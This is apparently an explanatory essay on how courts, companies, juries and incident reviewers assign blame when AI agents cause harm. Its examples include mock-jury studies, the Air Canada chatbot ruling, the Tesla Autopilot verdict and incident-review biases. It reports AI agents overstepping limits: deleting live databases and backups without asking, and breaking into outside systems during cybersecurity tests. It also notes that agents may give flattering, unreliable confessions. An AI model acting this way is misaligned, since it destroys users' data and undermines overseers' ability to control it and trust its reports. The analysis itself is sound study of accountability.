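Jurors meant different things by blaming the AI. One treated it as a wrongdoer in its own right, giving it 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had not checked with anyone. This juror saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company had not been directly involved. Another juror gave the AI 35% but was already thinking of the company, and said the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

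### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe fault that is first given to an AI system but ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured it against two reference divisions of fault, each of which would count as no leakage.

The absolute reference gives the AI's entire share to the deployer and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If V, D and U are the shares of the victim, deployer and user, the subscripts give the round, and *a* is the share that the AI had in the first round, then:

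Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

The proportional reference instead removes the AI and scales up the three remaining shares until they total 100, which means multiplying each by 100/(100 − *a*). Leakage is then whatever the victim and user receive beyond their scaled-up shares:

Proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − *a*)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − *a*)]

Three jurors who read about the leaked novel happened to divide the blame identically in the first round: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor who uploaded the book, and 15% to the AI. They then handled the AI's 15% differently.

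| Second-round answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company absorbs everything | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | About −8 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| The victim and user gain, and the company's share falls | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | About 17 |

The negative figure means the company received more than its proportional share. Such differences could cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the author lost $100,000, the court deducts the author's own share of fault, each defendant pays only its own share, and the editor has no money. The author would collect $55,000 under the first juror's answer and $30,000 under the third's.

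Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This measure leaves out two judgments in which the AI had received all the fault, because the user and victim had no shares to scale up. Both counts exclude very small changes.

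### Why neither reference is neutral

The two percentages describe the same answers. Anyone who quotes only the 73% has accepted that a deployer should inherit its AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for this view without endorsing it. One is that an employer generally answers for what its employees do wrong at work, so a company that replaces an employee with an agent should not escape responsibility by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Another is that a manufacturer can insure itself against harm from its products and spread the cost among its customers.

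The proportional reference preserves the ratios between the remaining parties, so it may look more neutral. American courts often divide a bankrupt wrongdoer's uncollectible share this way. But a bankrupt wrongdoer usually acted independently of the others, whereas an AI system is the product of one of the remaining parties. Scaling up also gives a victim part of the AI's fault merely because the victim already had some. Here, the author's share rises from 10 points to about 12. An equal split would be even harsher on the author, because each party would take five of the AI's 15 points.

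The fairest reference depends partly on why the juror blamed the AI. If the juror blamed it for deleting files without asking, it makes sense for the company to absorb the AI's share, because the company could have built in a request for confirmation. If the juror thought the restaurant owner's instructions had misled the AI, there is a better case for moving some of its share to the owner. The percentages alone do not distinguish between these jurors.

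The problem grows when the developer and deployer are different companies, as they are in the booking case. Suppose a reviewer gives the engineer 20 points, the booking firm 40, the developer 10 and the agent 30, and then has to remove the agent. If the firm absorbs the agent's share, the developer stays at 10. If all three remaining shares grow in proportion, the developer has about 14. If the developer absorbs the agent's share, it has 40, four times its original share, even though no one has learned anything new about the developer.

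Some of the leakage may come from jurors changing their minds. Every juror lost the option of blaming the AI before the second round, so there was no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still on the list. The third juror in the table lowered the company's share from 40 to 30, which removing the AI did not require, so that juror must also have changed their mind about the company, or about the author and editor. Jurors probably didn't forget their earlier answers, because the survey reminded them.

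Leakage to victims also depends on the victims having been careless. The researchers made the victims in their stories partly at fault to test legal rules that penalize such victims. The hotels in the booking case did nothing wrong, so blame for the agent would be more likely to leak to the engineer.

### How well the path model predicted the order of fault

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the path model of blame. Jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's cause, intention, obligation and capacity, and the researchers used the answers to rank the parties. Those that had caused the harm intentionally ranked first. Next came those that had caused it unintentionally but had both obligation and capacity, then those with only one of the two, then those with neither. Parties that had not caused the harm ranked last.

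In the second round, the model was good at predicting which of two parties would receive more fault. In comparisons between unintentional causes, the party it ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time, compared with about 58% if each juror's three shares had been shuffled at random among the parties. The model was poor at predicting when two parties would receive similar shares. When two parties had identical answers on all the factors, jurors gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for shuffled shares.

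In the story about the deleted data, the company and the restaurant owner were meant to have the same profile. Each contributed to the loss without intending it and could have prevented it, but neither had a duty to. The model does not explain why a juror would give one of them 40 points and the other 10. The juror might have a sensible reason that four yes-or-no questions can't capture, such as how easy prevention would have been, or might dislike technology companies.

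The design probably helped the model somewhat. Jurors read one line about each factor, for example that the company could easily have built a feature to ask before deleting files, and had to answer from that line alone. The results therefore show that people tend to assign fault according to the factors when they have been told about them. Reviewers at the booking firm would have to think of the questions themselves and find the answers in the logs.

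### When jurors could see who would pay

In the third round, a calculator showed how much money would change hands under each allocation. Some jurors learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to victims who are at least half at fault. This tested whether people would revise their findings to get the payout they wanted, much as in blame validation.

A few seem to have done so. One juror lowered the store owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the store owner to be paid, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Another raised the AI company's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, the threshold at which the company could have to pay the editor's share too. This juror now assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. None of the jurors who explained such a change mentioned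 the money.

Such changes were rare, however. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed a threshold after jurors learned about it. Among jurors who learned only about rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 (2.3%) crossed the same points without knowing they mattered. With all the rules pooled, learning about a threshold made an outcome favorable to the victim an estimated 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Most jurors kept their judgments of fault separate from their views about who should pay, at least for imaginary victims.

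### How a smaller human role moves blame to companies

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed people less when they had left the driving or fighting to a machine. Blame shifted to manufacturers and technology executives when the people were less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm. The pattern was the same whether participants rated how much blame each party deserved or divided a total among them.

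The two measures agree, so the shift toward companies was not produced by making participants share out a fixed total of blame. An engineer who approves each of an agent's commands resembles the human driver, while one who assigns it a week's work and returns at the end resembles the passenger. If the findings carry over from vehicles and weapons to office software, engineers would receive less blame for a deletion, and the companies more, as agents do longer tasks by themselves.

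People also divide responsibility between a human and an AI that only gives advice. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems with and without AI. Participants treated the AI-powered systems, but not the ordinary ones, as sharing responsibility with the driver. It made no difference whether the assistant warned the driver with words or with touch. The result is rather strange because participants still strongly regarded the AI assistants as tools, and people don't usually hold tools responsible.

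Longin and colleagues also found that participants held the AI assistants more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. If they had been using AI mainly as a scapegoat, they should have done the opposite. But they were judging someone else's drive, so they had no mistake of their own to excuse.

### Blaming one's own AI

The booking firm's engineer would have an obvious reason to blame the agent. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use AI as a scapegoat in this way. Participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and used advice from an AI app to decide which to pick. They then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous, and rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7.

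In the first experiment, with 410 participants, people blamed themselves more than the AI. Among those who had seen only the app's verdicts, self-blame averaged 5.34 and blame of the AI averaged 4.15. Those who had also seen visual explanations of the verdicts blamed the AI less (3.72) but did not blame themselves significantly more. A replication attempt with 501 new participants did not reproduce the effect of explanations.

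The second experiment also asked about the app's developers. Participants blamed themselves and the AI about equally, the developers less and the poisoned friend least. How much people blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves. A scapegoat should make people feel less guilty, so those who blamed the AI more should have blamed themselves less.

People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (correlation 0.63). It seems more likely that participants saw the AI and its makers as closely connected than that some people gave everyone high ratings, since self-blame should then have risen with blame for the AI too. A form that asked people to divide 100 points could have hidden this correlation, because each point given to the AI would have left one fewer for everyone else. The correlation also makes the absolute reference for leakage look more natural,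 since many people may already think of an AI's fault as partly its maker's.

The experiment is weak evidence about how people assign blame at work. Participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame for an imaginary poisoning, while an engineer who might be fired has a much stronger motive to find a scapegoat.

People may also involve an AI before they act because it makes selfishness feel more acceptable. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less than those who did not. The paper suggests that delegating the transfer made keeping the money feel less wrong. Alternatively, people who already planned to keep more may have been more likely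 to delegate.

Colleagues may not accept the AI as an excuse. Magni and Tang, in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, report that using AI increases the penalty for making mistakes at work. Feier and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that people reward a bad decision slightly more generously when the decision-maker relied on an algorithm. Their participants delegated a puzzle openly, under rules that allowed it, but coworkers may see the use of AI as cutting corners, or expect the person using it to check the results.

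### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails. The system then looks sound, even though the blamed operator had limited control. Elish developed the idea from accidents and their press coverage.

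At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also left a recurring problem with clogged filters unsolved for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error."

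In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane tilted so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as though the pilot had made things worse. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

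Shutting off the pumps and raising the nose both made matters worse, and Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Elish objects that "human error" in such reports nearly always means the operator's error, and seldom the designer's. Certification rules can have the same effect. An autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame. A reviewer might treat a coding agent's approval prompt the same way, and record that the software performed as designed because the agent asked and the engineer approved.

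Elish also describes a case in which this did not happen. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had spent months studying the causes, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk just after a highly publicized accident, and when they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

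### When developers receive the blame

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Carro and Lagnado found that participants heavily blamed a negligent developer, and Stojilović and colleagues found the same for the company behind a self-driving car. Gall and Stanton describe earlier research in which people blamed the automation and its designers more for a crash caused by automation than for an equally severe crash caused by a human. People also thought the victims of the automation's crash deserved more compensation.

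Beckers and colleagues' experiments on partly automated cars and Arnestad and colleagues' experiments on manual modes fit Elish's account better, because people blamed a human who had little chance to step in.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the human's assigned role. People tend to blame whoever was supposed to be watching or could have taken over, and to blame the company when nobody had that job. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), a survey about robotic surgery, partly supports this. Respondents held the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon was controlling the robot, and the manufacturer most responsible for technical faults. For autonomous robots they disagreed widely, but still chose the surgeon more often than anyone else, even though the surgeon made few of the decisions. A surgeon's general duty to a patient may be enough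 for people to blame the surgeon, even without any control over the robot.

The developers in these experiments had also sometimes done something plainly wrong, and participants knew it. Carro and Lagnado's participants read about the developer's negligence and the user's request within the same minute. Investigators of a real failure may learn what the operator did much sooner than what the developer did. At the booking firm, a reviewer could read the engineer's messages on the first morning, but would have to ask the developer for its test results and might wait weeks for them. If the reviewer has to divide 100 points before the results arrive, the developer will probably receive too few and the engineer too many, because nobody has seen the evidence against the developer.

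## How companies, regulators and courts assign responsibility

A company is often the first to explain an agent failure in public, before outsiders have seen any logs. Its explanation may be correct, but the company also has customers and possible lawsuits to think about. Courts get involved later and can demand evidence. They can order only people and organizations to pay, so they have to decide which of them is liable for what the agent did.

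### "User error" and "the AI did it"

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) brings together the different accounts that journalists and Amazon have given of several recent outages.

| Event | What journalists reported | What Amazon said |
|---|---|---|
| December outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business | It happened after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes (Financial Times) | It was a "user error" |
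| Later outages of Amazon's website and app | Internal documents named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" (CNBC and Financial Times), and the mention of AI later disappeared from the document (CNBC) | Only one incident involved AI, and its cause was unrelated to AI |
| March 2026 meeting about those outages | It was a "deep dive" | It was a regular weekly meeting |

The two columns contradict each other less than they seem to. An AI-assisted change can contribute to an outage without being what the company would call its cause, since an outage has many causes and which one people single out depends on their purpose. Someone may have deleted the reference to protect Amazon's reputation or because it was wrong, and we can't tell which from the deletion alone.

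In a published reply to the Financial Times, Amazon traced the December outage to misconfigured access controls and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Investigators could test part of that claim by giving engineers and Kiro the same task and the same excessive access in a copy of the system. If both damaged it about equally often, Amazon would have a good case. If Kiro damaged it much more often, the access controls would still need fixing, but saying that the tool made no difference would be misleading.

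"User error" is an odd description of this case because Amazon built the tool, ran the systems and employed the users. Blaming users defends a product that Amazon sells, but it leaves the fault inside the company. According to Nolan, Amazon also said of the later outages that its own systems had let a user's mistake do more damage than it should have. A review aimed at prevention would start with those systems and also examine how engineers were expected to work. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people have come to rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing the code.

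Nolan's headline gives the opposite kind of account, in which an AI agent "destroyed" a database. The database belonged to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent could not tell live systems from duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent erased years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and for letting it make changes from start to finish, which removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

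The headline omits the laptop and the missing checks. Grigorev includes both in his account but says little about Claude Code's developer. Users can decide how often Claude Code must ask for permission, but a reviewer might reasonably ask whether it should ever delete a live database without asking, even if the user's settings allow it. Grigorev may have been right to take the blame, but that he took it is not evidence that the developer could not have prevented the loss.

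People inside companies also blame the AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes a workplace where colleagues said "Kevin made a mistake" whenever errors appeared, referring to an AI system. The story comes from a participant in research led by Emma Wiles of Boston University on what happens when companies give AI agents names and places on the organization chart. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that this practice can change how people evaluate the work and who takes responsibility for it.

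SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wiles's team had 1,261 managers review documents containing planted errors. Managers caught fewer errors when the AI had a job title. They were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves, PYMNTS reports. Caution about an unfamiliar kind of colleague could explain the extra escalation, but not the missed errors. According to PYMNTS, the managers did not trust the AI more, but its job title changed where they placed responsibility. Giving an AI a name and a job title can therefore weaken human review before anything has gone wrong.

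### Who managers expect to answer

Many companies name a person in advance who is accountable for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 72% of an international panel of AI experts agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." One panelist, the chief executive Amit Shah, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker a fiction that enables "blame laundering." But the article argues that naming a single owner may simply move the blame to an employee who approved a system they didn't design, couldn't fully inspect and had little power to stop.

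This is another moral crumple zone, created by company policy. A named owner is still useful because someone has to respond when an agent starts deleting things, but people should not treat the name as a finding of fault. If the booking firm lists the engineer as the agent's owner but gives the engineer no authority to change its keys, the listing identifies whom to call but is little evidence of who could have prevented the loss.

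Managers seem unsure who should answer when AI fails at work. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a split on the question, with managers calling it unclear. The *2026 AI Adoption Report*, published in October by Wharton and GBK Collective, surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees of large American companies. According to its announcement, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 67% report using agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let agents act autonomously.

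In the same survey, 78% of leaders believed that employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. This gap may matter for blame, because a manager who wrongly thinks an engineer was trained to supervise an agent will overestimate what the engineer could have foreseen. The error would come from a factual mistake, not from anger or a wish to punish, and the firm could correct it by checking the training records. Employees may also underrate their training, particularly if they expect to be blamed.

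Other surveys also differ on who gets blamed. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found studies naming the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board, among others. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams, not employees, when unreviewed safety documents written by AI cause an injury. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to blame whoever is closest to the technology. But the workers were judging people above them, and reviewing safety documents is plausibly the job of those they blamed. Managers might judge the same injury differently.

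### An airline and its chatbot

A company that blames its AI in court faces the problem that an AI can't pay damages. Air Canada ran into this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's employees later told him the airline did not allow this, and he sought a refund.

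*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email exchange among legal scholars, discusses a tribunal's ruling on an airline chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

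The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had counted as a person, because employers are also responsible for what their employees do.

Air Canada also made a version of the "user error" argument, that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. An engineer supervising an agent is in a weaker position than Moffatt, because checking the agent's work may be part of the engineer's job.

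The tribunal held Air Canada liable without taking a view on whether a chatbot can deserve blame, but it still had to judge fault by asking whether the airline had taken reasonable care. That question is close to the path model's questions about obligation and capacity. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that acted on it. If the hotels sued the booking firm and the firm claimed that its agent had acted alone, it could expect a court to respond similarly. *Moffatt* would be less help in a dispute between the firm and the agent's developer, because Air Canada was the only defendant.

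SmarterArticles mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard for cases like these. It would classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that whoever controls an agent is liable for it. But three parties each had some control over the booking agent. The engineer set its task, the firm controlled its keys, and the developer decided when it had to ask for confirmation. A court would still have to decide whose control made them liable.

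### Paying without being at fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further than the Air Canada ruling because it can hold a developer liable even if the developer took all reasonable care. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

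Suppose a parent asks an agent to free up space on a home laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photos. A recovery company charges €1,800 to restore them. If the agent was defective, its developer owes the parent the €1,800, even if nobody was careless. The developer has some defenses. One is that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defense.

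How someone else's mistake affects the payment depends on who made it. If a repair shop had set up the laptop badly and this contributed to the loss, the developer would still owe the parent the full amount. But if the parent had carelessly switched off the agent's confirmation prompts, a court could reduce the payment or refuse it. So "user error" can still be a defense when the user is also the victim. To apply it, a judge has to decide how careless the parent was, which brings fault back into the decision.

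The model and the tool that acts on its output may come from different companies. Both companies can be liable if the model was defective and made the whole product defective, and the parent can then collect full compensation from either one. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, people blamed the acting component somewhat more than the language model that planned the theft. Under the directive, the parent doesn't have to establish which company was more to blame, though the two companies may later argue over who reimburses whom.

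The directive also deals with the shortage of evidence about developers. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, so the company cannot benefit from withholding its test results. The company can rebut this presumption, which is not a moral judgment that it is hiding something.

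These rules would do almost nothing for the booking firm, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The hotels would have to rely on their contracts or on national law. A parent who loses photos could claim under the directive, but it does not cover many of the workplace failures that agents have caused so far.

### A jury divides fault between a driver and Tesla

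*Benavides v. Tesla* is a better guide to how a court might divide fault between the user and the maker of an automated system. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. He later testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

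In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, making Tesla's total about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

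The compensatory award divides a loss, while the punitive award punishes Tesla and aims to deter it and others. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore had to pay nearly twice the victims' entire compensation. A reader would think the jury had mostly blamed the driver or mostly blamed Tesla, depending on whether they looked only at the percentages or only at the money.

The legal rule matters as much as the percentages. Under a rule like the European one, in which a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes, the same findings would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million of the compensation, even though the jurors' opinion of McGee would be unchanged. This compares only the rules, since European courts usually award much smaller sums and might have judged the alleged defect differently.

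### Comparing courts with lay judgments

The Miami jurors were lay people too, so the verdict doesn't show how legal experts would have divided the fault. Unlike most participants in blame experiments, the jurors heard weeks of evidence, followed instructions about the law and had to agree with one another. They also learned a good deal about Tesla, including crash data that the victims' side recovered after the company had said it could not find them. Beckers and colleagues' participants read only a short story, and held the driver far more responsible than the manufacturer.

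Fuller evidence about Tesla may have moved the jurors toward a more even division, but the two results aren't comparable enough to show it. Beckers and colleagues collected separate ratings, while the jury had to divide 100% of the fault. The crashes also differed, and another jury might have divided the fault in *Benavides* differently after hearing the same witnesses.

The jurors' form also had no line for Autopilot itself. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors faulted an AI system when given the option. If any of the Miami jurors also faulted Autopilot, they had to assign that fault to Tesla or McGee. Nobody asked them whether they did, so there is no way to measure blame leakage in the verdict.

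For the same reason, neither the verdict nor Amazon's "user error" statement is evidence of psychological bias. The jurors may have been angry at Tesla, or they may have thought that a company selling a system called Autopilot should expect drivers to look away. Amazon may have been protecting Kiro or describing the outage accurately. To detect bias, researchers would have to hold the relevant facts constant and change an irrelevant one, as Alicke did with the speeding driver's motive, but courts and companies handle each case only once.

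The verdict is also a poor guide to prevention. The driver's 67% share of the fault doesn't mean that two-thirds of the safety effort should go into drivers. Tesla can change how Autopilot responds to an inattentive driver in every car it updates, while warning McGee would reach only one person.

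## How blame distorts incident reviews

A company reviewing its own agent's failure can concentrate on preventing another, whereas a jury has to divide the loss between the parties. But blame can influence which events the company's reviewers examine, what evidence they gather, how far back they trace the causes and what they change. Some companies run "blameless" reviews for this reason, though critics argue that blame provides useful information.

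### Which failures get a review

Most reviews start because something was damaged. An agent that borrows a key and deletes a live database gets a full inquiry, while one that borrows the same key and happens to delete an empty volume may get no attention.

Severity is a good reason to investigate more thoroughly, because it indicates how much harm another failure would do. Ezell and colleagues argue that a severe incident can justify giving investigators access to sensitive material, such as the model's internal workings. They also suggest that companies keep logs longer where failures could be severe, for example when agents can spend a user's money, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

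The severity of an incident is poor evidence of how badly anyone behaved. Suppose 200 engineers let agents clean up test environments using the same key, which has more permissions than the task needs. None of them checks the permissions, and one agent destroys live data. A review will find that this agent's engineer never checked, and the engineer will look unusually careless because nobody reviewed the other 199.

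*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. In one story, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated this decision more favorably if the man survived than if he died, although they knew the same odds as the doctor in both cases. Baron and Hershey found similar effects in five studies of medical decisions and gambles. When asked whether outcomes should count, students said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

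Students in the original bypass experiment judged both outcomes, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants still rated the decision better when it succeeded, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Specialists judging work in their own field also rate the same care more harshly when the injury is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, used 21 cases in which patients had been harmed during anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury, from temporary to plausibly permanent or the reverse. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the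 care was appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change increased it by 28.

The experiment is among the best evidence about professional reviewers, although it involved doctors, not AI agents. The anesthesiologists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, so explicit criteria might have reduced the effect. They may also have sensibly inferred that a permanent injury could mean the patient went without oxygen for longer than an incomplete case summary indicated.

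An invented example shows when such an inference is reasonable. Suppose engineers skip the check on an agent's key in 20% of cleanups, and that live data disappear in 5% of those cleanups and in 1% of the others. A reviewer who knows only that data disappeared should estimate the chance that the engineer skipped the check at

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 56%

That is well above the original 20%, so the loss is evidence of a skipped check. But once the log shows whether the engineer checked, the loss tells reviewers nothing more about it. And if the length of the outage depends only on the age of the backup, a two-day outage is no better evidence of a skipped check than a two-hour one.

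Reviewers can search for the behavior itself instead of selecting cases by the damage they caused. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some relevant transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, so Anthropic scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. This second search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Few companies could run a search that large, and the booking firm has far fewer transcripts to examine. But even a small sample of runs in which nothing went wrong would show whether its engineer did anything unusual.

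### What evidence reviewers collect

Reviewers who know how an incident ended see the earlier facts differently. Fischhoff tested this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read the same short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. The bias persisted in a further experiment, in which Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

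Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias can occur even when the odds are known, as with the 8% risk of the bypass operation. In the path model, foreseeing a harm is part of the capacity to prevent it, so hindsight bias can increase blame even if a reviewer follows every step of the model.

After the deletion at the booking firm, the setting that allowed the key to access live data will look like an obvious warning, though the day before it was one line among thousands. A reviewer who thinks the engineer ignored a warning may look mainly for incriminating evidence, as many participants did in Mazzocco and Alicke's subway experiment.

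Ezell and colleagues' framework could help because it links each possible cause of an agent failure to the records needed to test it.

| Type of cause | What it includes | Records that help test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, training documentation, records of recent changes |
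| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information it could get | User prompts, web pages and other material the agent read, tool permissions, tool errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly between actions, carrying an action out wrongly | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's written reasoning and record of actions can help investigators test for all three types of cause. To rerun a failure, they also need the model's exact version and settings.

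Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what the agent did, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two types of cause. A reviewer who concludes that the agent misread the volume's label has found only the last step before the harm.

The categories can overlap. For example, a badly designed reward could be a flaw in the system or in how someone defined the task. The paper recommends choosing whichever category helps identify a fix.

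Some of the evidence may soon be deleted. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. A reviewer who spends the first month questioning the engineer might find that the developer has already deleted the logs.

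People outside the companies have even less information. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles, which rarely include activity logs or system details. Researchers can use these collections to help identify trends, but usually can't use them to establish why a particular agent failed.

### An agent's confession

The PocketOS deletion became famous partly because the agent seemed to admit its guilt. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups with a single command on April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and published the exchange under the title "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing."

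The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself. When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text based on the conversation so far, which includes the record of what it did and a question that may already imply wrongdoing. The model doesn't consult a separate memory of what produced the command, and another model could write an equally convincing confession from the same log. Training that rewards flattery may make these explanations less reliable, because an angry user who asks why an agent broke the rules invites it to agree that it did.

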